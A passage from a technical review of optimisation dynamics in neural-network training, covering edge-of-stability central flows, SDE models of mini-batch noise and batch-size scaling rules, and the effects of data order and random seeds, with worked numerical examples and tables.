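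They also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they had predicted, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions and better test accuracy. Because the learning rate affects training in other ways too, they ran a control in which they added the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly, and this also improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10. This shows that such a penalty can help, but not that it accounts for most of the benefit of a high learning rate.

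The correction works only when the curvature is low. On a quadratic loss with η = 0.1, the three methods multiply the error by the following factors at each step.

| Curvature | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 15 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 21 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

At curvatures of 15 and 21, the corrected flow is only slightly closer to gradient descent than gradient flow is, and at 21 it shrinks an error that gradient descent enlarges. To match gradient descent exactly, a flow would have to shrink the error at the rate

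λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

and the correction supplies only the second term. Adding more terms doesn't help at high curvature, because the series diverges once ηλ exceeds 1. Beyond that point the error changes sign at every step, which a smooth flow towards the minimum cannot reproduce. At the edge of stability, ηλ is about 2.

The correction also omits the oscillation. The force that lowers the sharpness is proportional to z², but the modified loss contains no z. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) tested the corrected flow on neural networks in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. It was slightly more accurate than gradient flow while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the discrepancy between gradient flow and gradient descent arises.

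### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead average over the oscillations. The average of z is zero, so the bouncing term drops out of the averaged gradient. The average of z² is not zero. Calling it σ², they obtain

dθ/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The central flow is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The sharpness is observed to stay near the threshold 2/η once it gets there, so σ² is set to the only value that keeps it exactly constant, 2α/β. This is also the balance point in the equations of Damian and colleagues. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and finding it requires solving an optimisation problem at each moment.

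The flow can also be described as a projection. It removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness above 2/η and follows the rest. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along this path never rises, though it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. The measured training loss is higher because the weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs along its floor. With one oscillating direction, the average difference is σ²/η. If η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0001, the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss. The training loss can therefore rise briefly because the oscillation has grown, even while the loss along the central flow is still falling.

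In this description, the learning rate sets the speed of training and also changes its path by limiting sharpness. Under gradient flow, it affects only the speed.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for central flows is mainly experimental. Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested six architectures, including a transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 or a synthetic sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow, much closer than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the size of the oscillations and the network's outputs on individual examples.

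The central flow matches real training less closely at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other non-smooth components. The match is also often worse with cross-entropy than with squared error, which matters for language models because they train with cross-entropy. The calculations also take too much compute for large networks. Researchers have seen the edge of stability in larger networks, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues expect the central flow to work there too, but they could not test this.

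The analysis covers only full-batch training. With mini-batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, and it isn't clear that any single smooth path runs through the middle of the random steps.

### Adaptive optimisers

Adam and RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divide each step by √ν, where ν is the running average of the squared gradient. What matters for stability is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. For RMSProp, the threshold is still 2/η. Momentum raises it to

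(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the fraction of the running average of gradients that carries over from one step to the next. At the usual value of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports training a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. At every learning rate tried, the preconditioned sharpness rose and settled close to 38/η.

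Adaptive optimisers can also restore stability without reducing the curvature of the loss. Oscillations make the gradients larger, which raises ν and shrinks the steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows an RMSProp run in which the preconditioned sharpness stayed around its threshold while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. The argument that large learning rates lead to flat solutions therefore applies to plain gradient descent but doesn't carry over directly to Adam.

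Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived central flows for RMSProp and for a simpler version that uses one step size for all the weights. In the simpler version, the optimiser's actual step size at the edge of stability averages 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever learning rate the developer chose. The chosen rate controls only the strength of the sharpness penalty. A higher rate often slows progress at first, but it leads to regions of lower curvature where the optimiser can take larger steps. When they removed the penalty from the flow, the loss fell more slowly in the long run.

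*The Road Taken* (2026) reports that training sometimes settles away from the predicted threshold, by an amount that depends heavily on the optimiser, and proposes a recalibrated threshold that removes most of the difference.

### Newer continuous models

The original central flows did not cover momentum, and they average away each cycle of self-stabilisation. Several models from 2026 address these gaps. In *Edge Flow* (2026), Marion uses three coupled equations, for the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its size z. The last of these is

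dz/dt = (S − 2/η) z

In Edge Flow, the limit on sharpness emerges because a larger z pushes the centre towards lower curvature, whereas the central flow imposes the limit directly. Edge Flow also reproduces the overshoot in sharpness when a network first reaches the threshold. A basic simulation takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent.

Regis and Chewi's rod flow treats two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, and follows the rod's midpoint, length and direction. The first version for Adam failed at β₁ = 0.9 and couldn't follow training through the transition to the edge of stability. Regis and Chewi fixed both problems in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), where they also derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW.

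They also explained how the two kinds of flow are related. Training at the edge of stability has three time scales: the weights flip from side to side at every step, the oscillation grows and decays over many steps, and the centre drifts slowly. Rod flow averages over only the flips, while central flow also averages over the growth and decay. In a run with two eigenvalues at the threshold, averaging the rod over 250 steps gave nearly the same pattern of oscillation as the central flow.

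Regis and Chewi tested their flows on three small image networks, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. For gradient descent, rod flow and central flow both stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than gradient flow. For Adam at its usual settings, they stayed 20 to 30 times closer than the corresponding small-step flow in two of the networks, but only about six times closer in the convolutional one.

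The error grew as more eigenvalues reached the threshold. In a longer run with gradient descent, it rose about tenfold when the second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when the third did. Regis and Chewi have not proved a bound on the error, and their flows still apply only to full-batch training. The largest of the three networks had about 157,000 parameters, and Olmo 3 32B has roughly 200,000 times as many.

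### Which gradient-flow results survive

How accurately a gradient-flow result describes gradient descent depends mainly on whether the sharpness has reached 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that gradient flow approximates gradient descent well when the sharpness is below this threshold. Nobody has fully explained why, since the proven bounds on the distance between the two grow exponentially with time and are far too loose.

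| Under gradient flow | With finite full-batch steps |
|---|---|
| The loss never rises | True below the threshold. At the edge, the loss rises and falls, but it decreases in the long run |
| a² − b² stays constant in the two-weight network | False. Each step reduces the difference slightly while the network still has an error to correct |
| Linear networks learn strong patterns first | True if the learning rate is low enough for every pattern to be stable |
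| Error patterns shrink as exp(−λt) in the kernel regime | Accurate for slow patterns, poor for fast ones, and false when λ exceeds 2/η |
| The sharpness can rise far above 2/η | False. It stops near 2/η |

In the two-weight network with equal weights, the sharpness at the solution is 2y, where y is the target, so the result about strong patterns requires a learning rate below 1/y. At a rate of 0.1, the result covers only targets smaller than 10.

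These results complicate the Discretization Hypothesis. Finite steps still approximate a smooth path beyond the threshold, but that path differs from gradient flow and depends on the learning rate. Taking the learning rate to zero therefore removes the limit on sharpness as well as the oscillations. This most threatens conclusions about which solution training reaches when many fit the data equally well. For example, a proof that gradient flow reaches a particular solution doesn't show that a practical run will reach the same one.

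For safety, the important question is whether two such solutions behave differently on inputs outside the training data. Central flows can't answer this alone, because Cohen, Damian and colleagues treat the loss as a black box. Their theory gives the strength of the sharpness penalty but not its effect on what the network learns. That effect may also be uneven, since *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) argues that the regime influences learning on some parts of the data more than others.

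## Mini-batch noise and the optimiser

The theories of the previous section assume that training uses all the data at every step. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch, which introduces a random error. Theorists usually model this error as continuous random motion on top of gradient flow, and the model gives rules for changing the learning rate when the batch size changes. Researchers disagree about whether the noise affects only how fast a network reaches a solution or also which solution it reaches.

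### From mini-batches to random motion

Let ∇ℓ_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and ∇L the average over all the examples. If a batch consists of B independent random draws, its gradient is

g = ∇L + ξ

where the noise ξ averages to zero and has covariance C/B. The matrix C is the average of (∇ℓ_i − ∇L)(∇ℓ_i − ∇L)ᵀ over the examples, so it measures how much their gradients differ. A batch four times as large halves the typical error.

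One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by −η∇L − ηξ, and the random part of this move has covariance η²C/B. As in gradient flow, let each step take a time η, so that a time t contains t/η steps. If the weights move little during that time, the systematic moves add up to −t∇L. The random moves are independent, so their covariances also add up:

(t/η) × η²C/B = t (η/B) C

The continuous process with this mean and covariance is a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

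dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, whose displacement over a time t is normally distributed with variance t in each direction. The ratio η/B is the noise scale. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) sets out the case where the learning rate follows a schedule. Time is then the running total of the learning rates, and the noise scale at each moment is the current learning rate divided by B. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore reduces the noise scale as much as making the batch ten times larger.

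The linear scaling rule follows. Multiplying both the batch size B and the learning rate η by 4 leaves η/B unchanged, and each step covers four times as much time. A run with a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and 40,000 steps should therefore behave like one with a batch size of 512, a learning rate of 0.4 and 10,000 steps.

A single weight θ with loss ½θ² and gradient noise of variance 1 per example shows where the rule stops working. The weight eventually fluctuates around zero. The SDE predicts a variance of η/(2B) for these fluctuations, whereas the exact value under SGD is η/(B(2 − η)).

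| Learning rate | Batch size | Variance in the SDE | Variance under SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00053 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.00050 | 0.00067 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00100 |
| 1.9 | 1,900 | 0.00050 | 0.01000 |

All four runs have the same noise scale, so the SDE predicts the same variance for all of them. The real variance grows without bound as the learning rate approaches 2, which is the stability threshold for a curvature of 1.

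### What the equation assumes

The derivation requires small steps because it holds the gradient and C fixed over many steps. Proofs that SGD stays close to the SDE require a learning rate below some small, unspecified constant. They also guarantee closeness only on average, meaning that the expected value of any suitably smooth function of the weights differs between SGD and the SDE by at most a constant times η.

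Plain gradient flow can meet the same guarantee because the noise changes these averages only by order η. According to *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), gradient flow is therefore the simplest valid model of SGD unless the noise covariance grows as η shrinks. The theorem can't show that the noise term improves on gradient flow, so we need experiments to test whether it does.

The SDE also assumes Gaussian noise. Sums of many independent errors are close to Gaussian unless a few batches produce extreme gradients. Some researchers have reported such extremes, known as heavy tails, but Li, Malladi and Arora proved in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021) that the measurement behind some of these reports can indicate heavy tails even when the noise is Gaussian. Whether real gradient noise has heavy tails remains open.

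Finally, the equation requires the covariance C, which changes as the weights move. For Olmo 3 32B, C would have about 10²¹ entries, so theorists often use a simplified form. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes simulations in which the noise strength depended on the training loss. The simulations qualitatively matched real runs on training loss, test loss and the sparsity of the learned features. But this is a weak test, because the experimenters chose a constant for each setting to match the run.

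### Where the equation holds and fails

Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at many closely spaced times. Li and colleagues devised a method called SVAG that needs less computation. Each step uses a learning rate of η/l and combines the gradients of two independent batches, with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. These weights sum to 1, so the average gradient stays the same. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance grows l-fold, which compensates for the smaller learning rate. SVAG is ordinary SGD at l = 1 and provably approaches the SDE as l grows.

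For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, SVAG's validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for all values of l up to 32, so the SDE described that run well. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, which gives the same noise scale, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD's.

An experimenter can predict this failure from a single run with a small batch. Once training levels off at a constant learning rate, they measure the squared size of the full gradient, G, and the total variance of the mini-batch gradient, N. Li and colleagues prove that linear scaling must fail if the batch grows by a factor of more than 2(1 + N/G), where failure means that the size of the weights, the gradient or the noise differs from the scaled prediction by more than a factor of √2. If N is three times G, for example, the limit is an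 eightfold increase.

*How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases* (2024) presents this as a way to find the largest batch that linear scaling allows without losing performance. The theorem only establishes when the linear rule must fail, though in the experiments the rule also failed close to the predicted point. The proof covers networks with normalisation layers, and the factor of √2 was chosen empirically. The linear rule can also hold where the SDE doesn't, so the rule's success is not evidence for the SDE.

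In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4 per cent, the Gaussian version 89.3 and noise-free full-batch training 75.5. The exact shape of the noise made almost no difference, but removing the noise without changing anything else lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

### The square-root rule for Adam

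Adam needs a different rule because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which includes the noise. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a constant gradient ḡ and noise of standard deviation σ. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, each step is about ηg/σ, where η is the learning rate and g is the noisy gradient. After k steps, the weight has moved by kηḡ/σ on average, with variance kη².

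Making the batch four times larger halves σ. Preserving both the average and the variance then requires doubling the learning rate η and dividing the number of steps by four. In general, the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

The full rule also changes Adam's other settings. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past values fade from Adam's running averages of gradients and squared gradients. When the batch size is multiplied by κ, the rule multiplies 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ and divides the small constant epsilon by √κ. For a fourfold larger batch, β₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.999 to 0.996. For a tenfold larger batch, β₁ reaches zero, so the rule can't be applied to larger increases when β₁ starts at the usual 0.9.

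Malladi and colleagues proved that Adam with these changes approximates the same SDE at both batch sizes, under conditions similar to those for SGD. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch from 256 to 8,192 changed accuracy by at most 3 per cent. In larger tests, including RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT model, accuracy on images differed by at most 1.5 per cent, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on language differed by at most 0.5.

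The square-root rule assumes that noise dominates the gradient. When the gradient dominates, Adam divides it by its own size, so each weight moves by about η regardless of batch size, and no SDE of this kind exists. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of possible scaling rules, ranging from one in which the squared gradient still affects Adam's step size to one that agrees with the square-root rule. Which rule suits a run therefore depends on its ratio of noise to gradient, which can change during training.

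### How noise could choose a solution

The theoretical case that noise shapes the solution is clearest for label noise. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) studied training that adds a fresh random error of ±σ to the labels at every step. They proved that SGD comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it penalises curvature. At larger learning rates, R penalises the largest eigenvalues disproportionately.

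In the two-weight network f = ab from the previous section, each step multiplied a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so the difference stopped changing once the error r reached zero. With label noise, r stays at about σ in size even after the network has learned the true target. If η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the difference shrinks by about 1 per cent per step and halves in about 70 steps. Gradient flow ended at a = 3.07, b = 0.65, where the eigenvalues sum to 9.85. Label noise pushes the weights from there towards a = b = 1.41, where the sum is 4.

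Ordinary mini-batch noise has no such lasting effect in a network that fits every example exactly. Every ∇ℓ_i is then zero, so C is zero and SGD stops changing the weights. The theorem also starts from a network that has almost fitted its training data. Pretraining on text does not reach that point. The same opening can continue in many ways, and the run stops long before its loss is near zero.

Mini-batches can still make a sharp minimum unstable. Suppose half the examples have curvature 20 along one weight and the other half have none, with the minimum in the same place for all of them. Full-batch descent sees a curvature of 10 and is stable up to a learning rate of 0.2. With a batch of one, the average squared error grows once the rate exceeds 0.1. For an average curvature λ and a variance s² between examples, the condition for stability is

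η < 2λ/(λ² + s²/B)

A batch of 10 raises the limit in this example to about 0.18. SGD can therefore leave a minimum where full-batch descent would stay, which is one explanation for the common finding that small batches lead to flatter solutions. But flatness alone doesn't guarantee good generalisation. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes the curvature without changing any output.

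Chen, Kunin and colleagues argue in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that noise also favours simpler networks. With common activation functions, a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient from any batch, so it stays at zero. Two identical units receive identical gradients and stay identical. Noise can pull a network towards such states even when the average gradient pushes it away.

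This happens because random multiplication can shrink a typical weight even while the average weight grows. If each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average factor is 1.05. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical weight has shrunk to about 0.005 of its starting size. In the continuous version, dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW, the weight collapses to zero whenever μ < ζ²/2. Near a state with zero gradient noise, ζ² is proportional to η/B, so enough noise can hold weights at a local maximum of the training loss.

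In a two-layer linear network, this effect prevents the network from learning any pattern whose strength is below a threshold set by the noise. That can reduce overfitting, because weak patterns in a training set are often accidental. When Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. Keeping the rate high after test accuracy had levelled off reduced their number further and improved accuracy once the rate dropped.

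If η/B controlled the collapse, reducing the batch size should have a similar effect to raising the learning rate. But changing the batch size had complicated effects on the number of independent units. The experiments are therefore better evidence that high learning rates simplify networks than that mini-batch noise simplifies them.

### Matching SGD without noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match SGD with full-batch training in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They trained a ResNet-18 using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step and changed the procedure in stages.

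| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, ten times as many epochs and a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on gradient size (clipping) | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Clipping, a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

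Much of the original gap therefore came from taking too few steps and from unstable training. The penalty closed most of the rest. It is (η/4) times the average of ‖∇L_B‖² over blocks of B examples, where ∇L_B is the gradient on one block. Averaged over random blocks,

‖∇L_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + tr(C)/B

where tr(C) is the sum of the gradient variances over all the weights. The first term is Barrett and Dherin's penalty for finite steps. The second penalises disagreement between examples, so it reproduces an effect of mini-batch noise without any randomness. Adding the same penalty to SGD brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if SGD already had that effect.

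These runs still altered the images randomly during training. Geiping and colleagues then replaced the random alterations with a fixed dataset ten times as large. With no randomness left, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.20 for SGD on the same data. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, compared with 90.07 for SGD after careful tuning.

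These results show that training can reach SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 without noise. Noise may still influence the solution in an ordinary run, since the experimenters had to add a substitute for it. Defenders of the Discretization Hypothesis can reply that a penalty can replace noise, and the results support this. However, the penalty requires a lot of computation, and nobody has shown that it reproduces SGD's behaviour on individual inputs.

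### One pass or many

All the image runs above made many passes over their data. Language models are usually pretrained in a single pass, and Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that noise has a different effect in that setting. They trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text, and two image networks on large datasets. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps to separate the effect of noise on the solution from its effect on the computation required.

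When networks trained on repeated passes over a small dataset, large batches often improved faster at first but ended with a higher test loss than small ones. In a single pass, large batches did better at every stage. One of the image experiments only approximated a single pass, because the network trained for ten epochs on altered copies of ImageNet images.

Vyas and colleagues propose that, in single-pass training, noisy runs deviate randomly around a "golden path", the route that noise-free gradient descent would take. They prove that for a quadratic loss with constant Gaussian noise, the average path of SGD is exactly that of gradient descent. To test the idea in GPT-2-small, they increased the batch from 64 to 512 sequences after 2,880 steps. The loss fell sharply and then followed the time-shifted loss curve of a run that used the larger batch throughout. If noise had led the network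 to a different kind of solution, reducing it should not have had this effect.

They also compared predictions, measuring the distance between two models on each test input as half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. After the noise in a run fell, its average distance to a large-batch run was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch runs with different seeds. Noise therefore had no visible lasting effect beyond the variation between seeds. But the test averages over about 32,000 samples, so it could miss a rare prompt on which noise consistently affects the predictions.

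Distinguishing training that makes a single pass over the data from training that repeats it reconciles much of the evidence. A network that repeats its data can fit the training set in many ways, and noise can influence which solution it reaches. In a single pass, each batch is a fresh sample, so the average gradient is the gradient of the loss on the whole data distribution. The run also usually stops far from a minimum, before the slow drift along equally good solutions can begin.

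The reconciliation is incomplete. Earlier theory predicts that SGD favours small gradients on individual batches even within one pass, but Vyas and colleagues saw no sign of this in their networks' predictions. They also found that weight decay can improve single-pass training, so regularisation can still have a role there.

Mini-batch noise may matter most for safety during fine-tuning, because developers use this stage to teach refusals and often repeat a small dataset. But the experiments on repeated data started from random weights and measured loss or accuracy, so they don't show how much noise affects refusals.

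### Small batches, momentum and Muon

Language-model developers have generally avoided very small batches because they seemed unstable. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this instability to Adam's settings. Most researchers keep β₂ fixed when they change the batch size. At β₂ = 0.95, a squared gradient loses half its weight in the running average after about 14 steps. Those steps cover about 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 14 at a batch size of one, so a few unusual examples can then change the size of every update.

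Marek and colleagues propose keeping this half-life constant in tokens. Reducing the batch size from 512 to one then raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. The rule of Malladi and colleagues gives the same value to four decimal places. With this change, training was stable even at a batch size of one. Marek and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which both very small and very large batches had done badly, and found that a higher β₂ made the small batches competitive.

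In their main experiment, they trained a model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens, in batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. At each batch size, they separately tuned plain SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a version of Adam that uses less memory). All four did best with the smallest batches, where their losses were similar. Larger batches made all of them worse and widened the gaps between them. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the lowest losses with batches of 1 and 512 were similar, but the smaller batch worked well across a much wider range of settings.

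This is compatible with the advantage of large batches in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, because Marek and colleagues gave every run the same number of tokens, whereas Vyas and colleagues compared equal numbers of steps. With sequences of 512 tokens, 600 million tokens allow about 1.2 million steps at a batch size of one but only 286 at 4,096. The small-batch run can therefore make more progress overall, even if each of its noisier steps achieves less.

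The number of steps may also explain why the choice of optimiser matters more for large batches. With few steps, each has to be long, and long steps overshoot and oscillate in directions of high curvature. Momentum averages successive gradients, which partly cancels these oscillations. It helps less when steps are short, because short steps don't overshoot. Momentum also doesn't remove mini-batch noise in the long run. At β₁ = 0.9, it spreads each gradient's effect over roughly ten steps without changing the total effect. Over hundreds of small steps, SGD therefore has nearly the same SDE with or without momentum.

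Muon changes the direction of the update as well. It makes the singular values of a hidden layer's momentum matrix, which measure the matrix's strength in different directions, nearly equal. If a gradient matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, plain SGD moves 100 times as far in the strong direction, while Muon moves about equally far in both. This speeds up learning in weak directions when they contain a real signal, but amplifies the noise when they don't. The derivations of the linear and square-root rules don't cover Muon, because its update depends on the whole matrix and not on each weight separately.

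Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that makes full use of the hardware. They tested their findings on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in pretraining and 4 billion in fine-tuning. Their largest batch held about 2 million tokens, a quarter of the size of Olmo 3 32B's. However, their poor results for large batches came from runs of a few hundred steps, while Olmo 3 32B trained for nearly 700,000. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how much a run as long as Olmo 3 32B's would gain from smaller batches.

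## Data order and random seeds

A random seed usually fixes both a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Changing the seed usually has a small effect on average loss, but it can have a much larger effect on what the network learns from later fine-tuning.

### Why most theories leave out order

Full-batch training has no batch order to choose. If each batch is an independent random sample, as in the stochastic differential equations of the previous section, any two orders of the same batches are equally likely. A theorem about the expected loss averages over all these orders, so it can't predict what one run would have learned from the same batches in another order.

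In practice, most developers shuffle a dataset and work through it, so the batches are not independent. They also choose part of the order deliberately, for example by saving specialised data for the end of pretraining. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites an analysis in which taking finite steps through shuffled data acts like adding a penalty to the loss. Barrett and Dherin's work describes a similar effect, but in this analysis the penalty is different for each order.

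### Two steps in two orders

Suppose a network with weights θ takes one gradient step on batch A and one on batch B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at θ, and H_A and H_B the Hessians there. The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the gradient on B from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The same reasoning applies in the other order, so the two endpoints are approximately

θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A
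θ_BA = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are the same in both orders and cancel, which leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

plus terms of order η³. The expression in brackets is called the Lie bracket of the two updates. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that the measured gap was between 0.99 and 1.00 times the predicted one for learning rates up to 0.01.

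For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1. Loss A has curvature 4 and its minimum at 0, so its gradient at the start is 4. Loss B has curvature 1 and its minimum at 2, so its gradient at the start is −1. With η = 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to 0.6, and a step on B then moves it to 0.74. In the other order, the weight moves to 1.1 and then to 0.66. The gap between the two results is 0.08, which matches the formula's value of 0.01 × (1 × 4 − 4 × (−1)). With η = 0.01, the gap is 0.0008, which is 100 times smaller.

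### How the gaps add up

Over many steps, the total effect depends on how the batches are arranged. The table continues the example with η = 0.01.

| Steps | Ending when A goes first | Ending when B goes first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each | 0.9704 | 0.9696 | 0.0008 |
| Ten on each, alternating | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.006 |
| Ten on each, in two blocks | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.064 |

Reversing the order of two blocks of m steps each takes m² swaps of neighbouring steps, and each swap changes the result by order η², so the two orders give results that differ by order (mη)². Since mη is the training time spent on each block, this gap stays the same size if the learning rate η shrinks and m grows to keep that time fixed. If steps from the two blocks alternate instead, reversing each pair takes only m swaps, and the gap shrinks in proportion to η. Two random shuffles typically fall between these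 cases, with a gap that shrinks like √η. A gradient flow analysis therefore needs to include the order of training stages, although it can leave out the order of well-shuffled data.

In this example, the effect of order also fades with further training. If both batches keep appearing and the learning rate falls slowly to zero, every order ends at 0.4, the only minimum of the combined loss. A neural network's loss has many minima, and *The Order Is The Message* points out that order can affect which one training reaches.

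Sweeney (2026) used the formula in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to do better on a third. The prediction depends on whether moving along the Lie bracket would raise or lower the third dataset's loss. With one step on each dataset, the formula chose the better order in about 98 per cent of instruction-tuning trials. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate set of 1,020 trials with Llama models, accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent at 20 steps to 65.3 per cent at 50. Because accuracy fell with more steps, and most of these language-model tests trained only 1 to 2 per cent of the parameters, the formula is a poor guide to the order of whole training stages.

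### Momentum makes recent order matter more

The first-order terms cancel only if every gradient has the same weight in the result. With momentum, early gradients have had more steps to take effect than late ones, so they have more weight. Sweeney (2026) showed in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this makes the order effect proportional to η instead of η². By the end of a 16-step window with AdamW at β₁ = 0.9, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last has a weight of 0.100.

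Suppose the one-weight example uses momentum with β₁ = 0.9, starting from an empty running average. With η = 0.1, the weight ends at 0.934 if A goes first and at 0.979 if B does. Reducing η tenfold now reduces the gap only tenfold, from 0.044 to 0.0045. The order effect also reverses, with the first batch now having more influence than the second. This extra effect comes mostly from the order of batches in the last few dozen steps before a measurement, because earlier gradients have already had almost their full effect.

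The noise from data order can still be large enough to mislead an experimenter. Sweeney fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture gave the wrong winner 33 per cent of the time at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and 44 per cent of the time at twice that rate. By Sweeney's formula, detecting the difference reliably at the lower rate would take about 65 shuffles per mixture. The differences in loss were only about 0.001, so choosing the wrong mixture would have had little effect on average performance.

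### Seeds and average performance

Kim and colleagues measured the two parts of the seed separately in September 2025. They trained their 300-million-parameter language model five times for each row of the table.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources contributed independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which suggests that either source alone can cause most of the variation. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the table doesn't show which source has the larger effect. Similarly, in ensembles, varying only the initial weights or only the data order produced most of the benefit of averaging several models,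 and varying the order helped slightly more.

Scores on individual benchmarks vary more visibly than loss. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the initial weights or shuffling the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent. Researchers comparing architectures at this scale often report gains of about 2 per cent, which could come from the choice of seed alone.

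### One changed weight

Either source may be enough partly because training amplifies small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it partway through, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They trained both copies on the same batches and removed every other source of randomness.

The finished networks were compared by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring how far the training loss rose along the way. A high barrier means that the networks ended in different valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when made after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through training, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced a barrier.

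Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, which would create a barrier between them even though they behave identically. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, but this did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the networks probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might change that conclusion. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the simplest mathematical model of chaos doesn't describe it.

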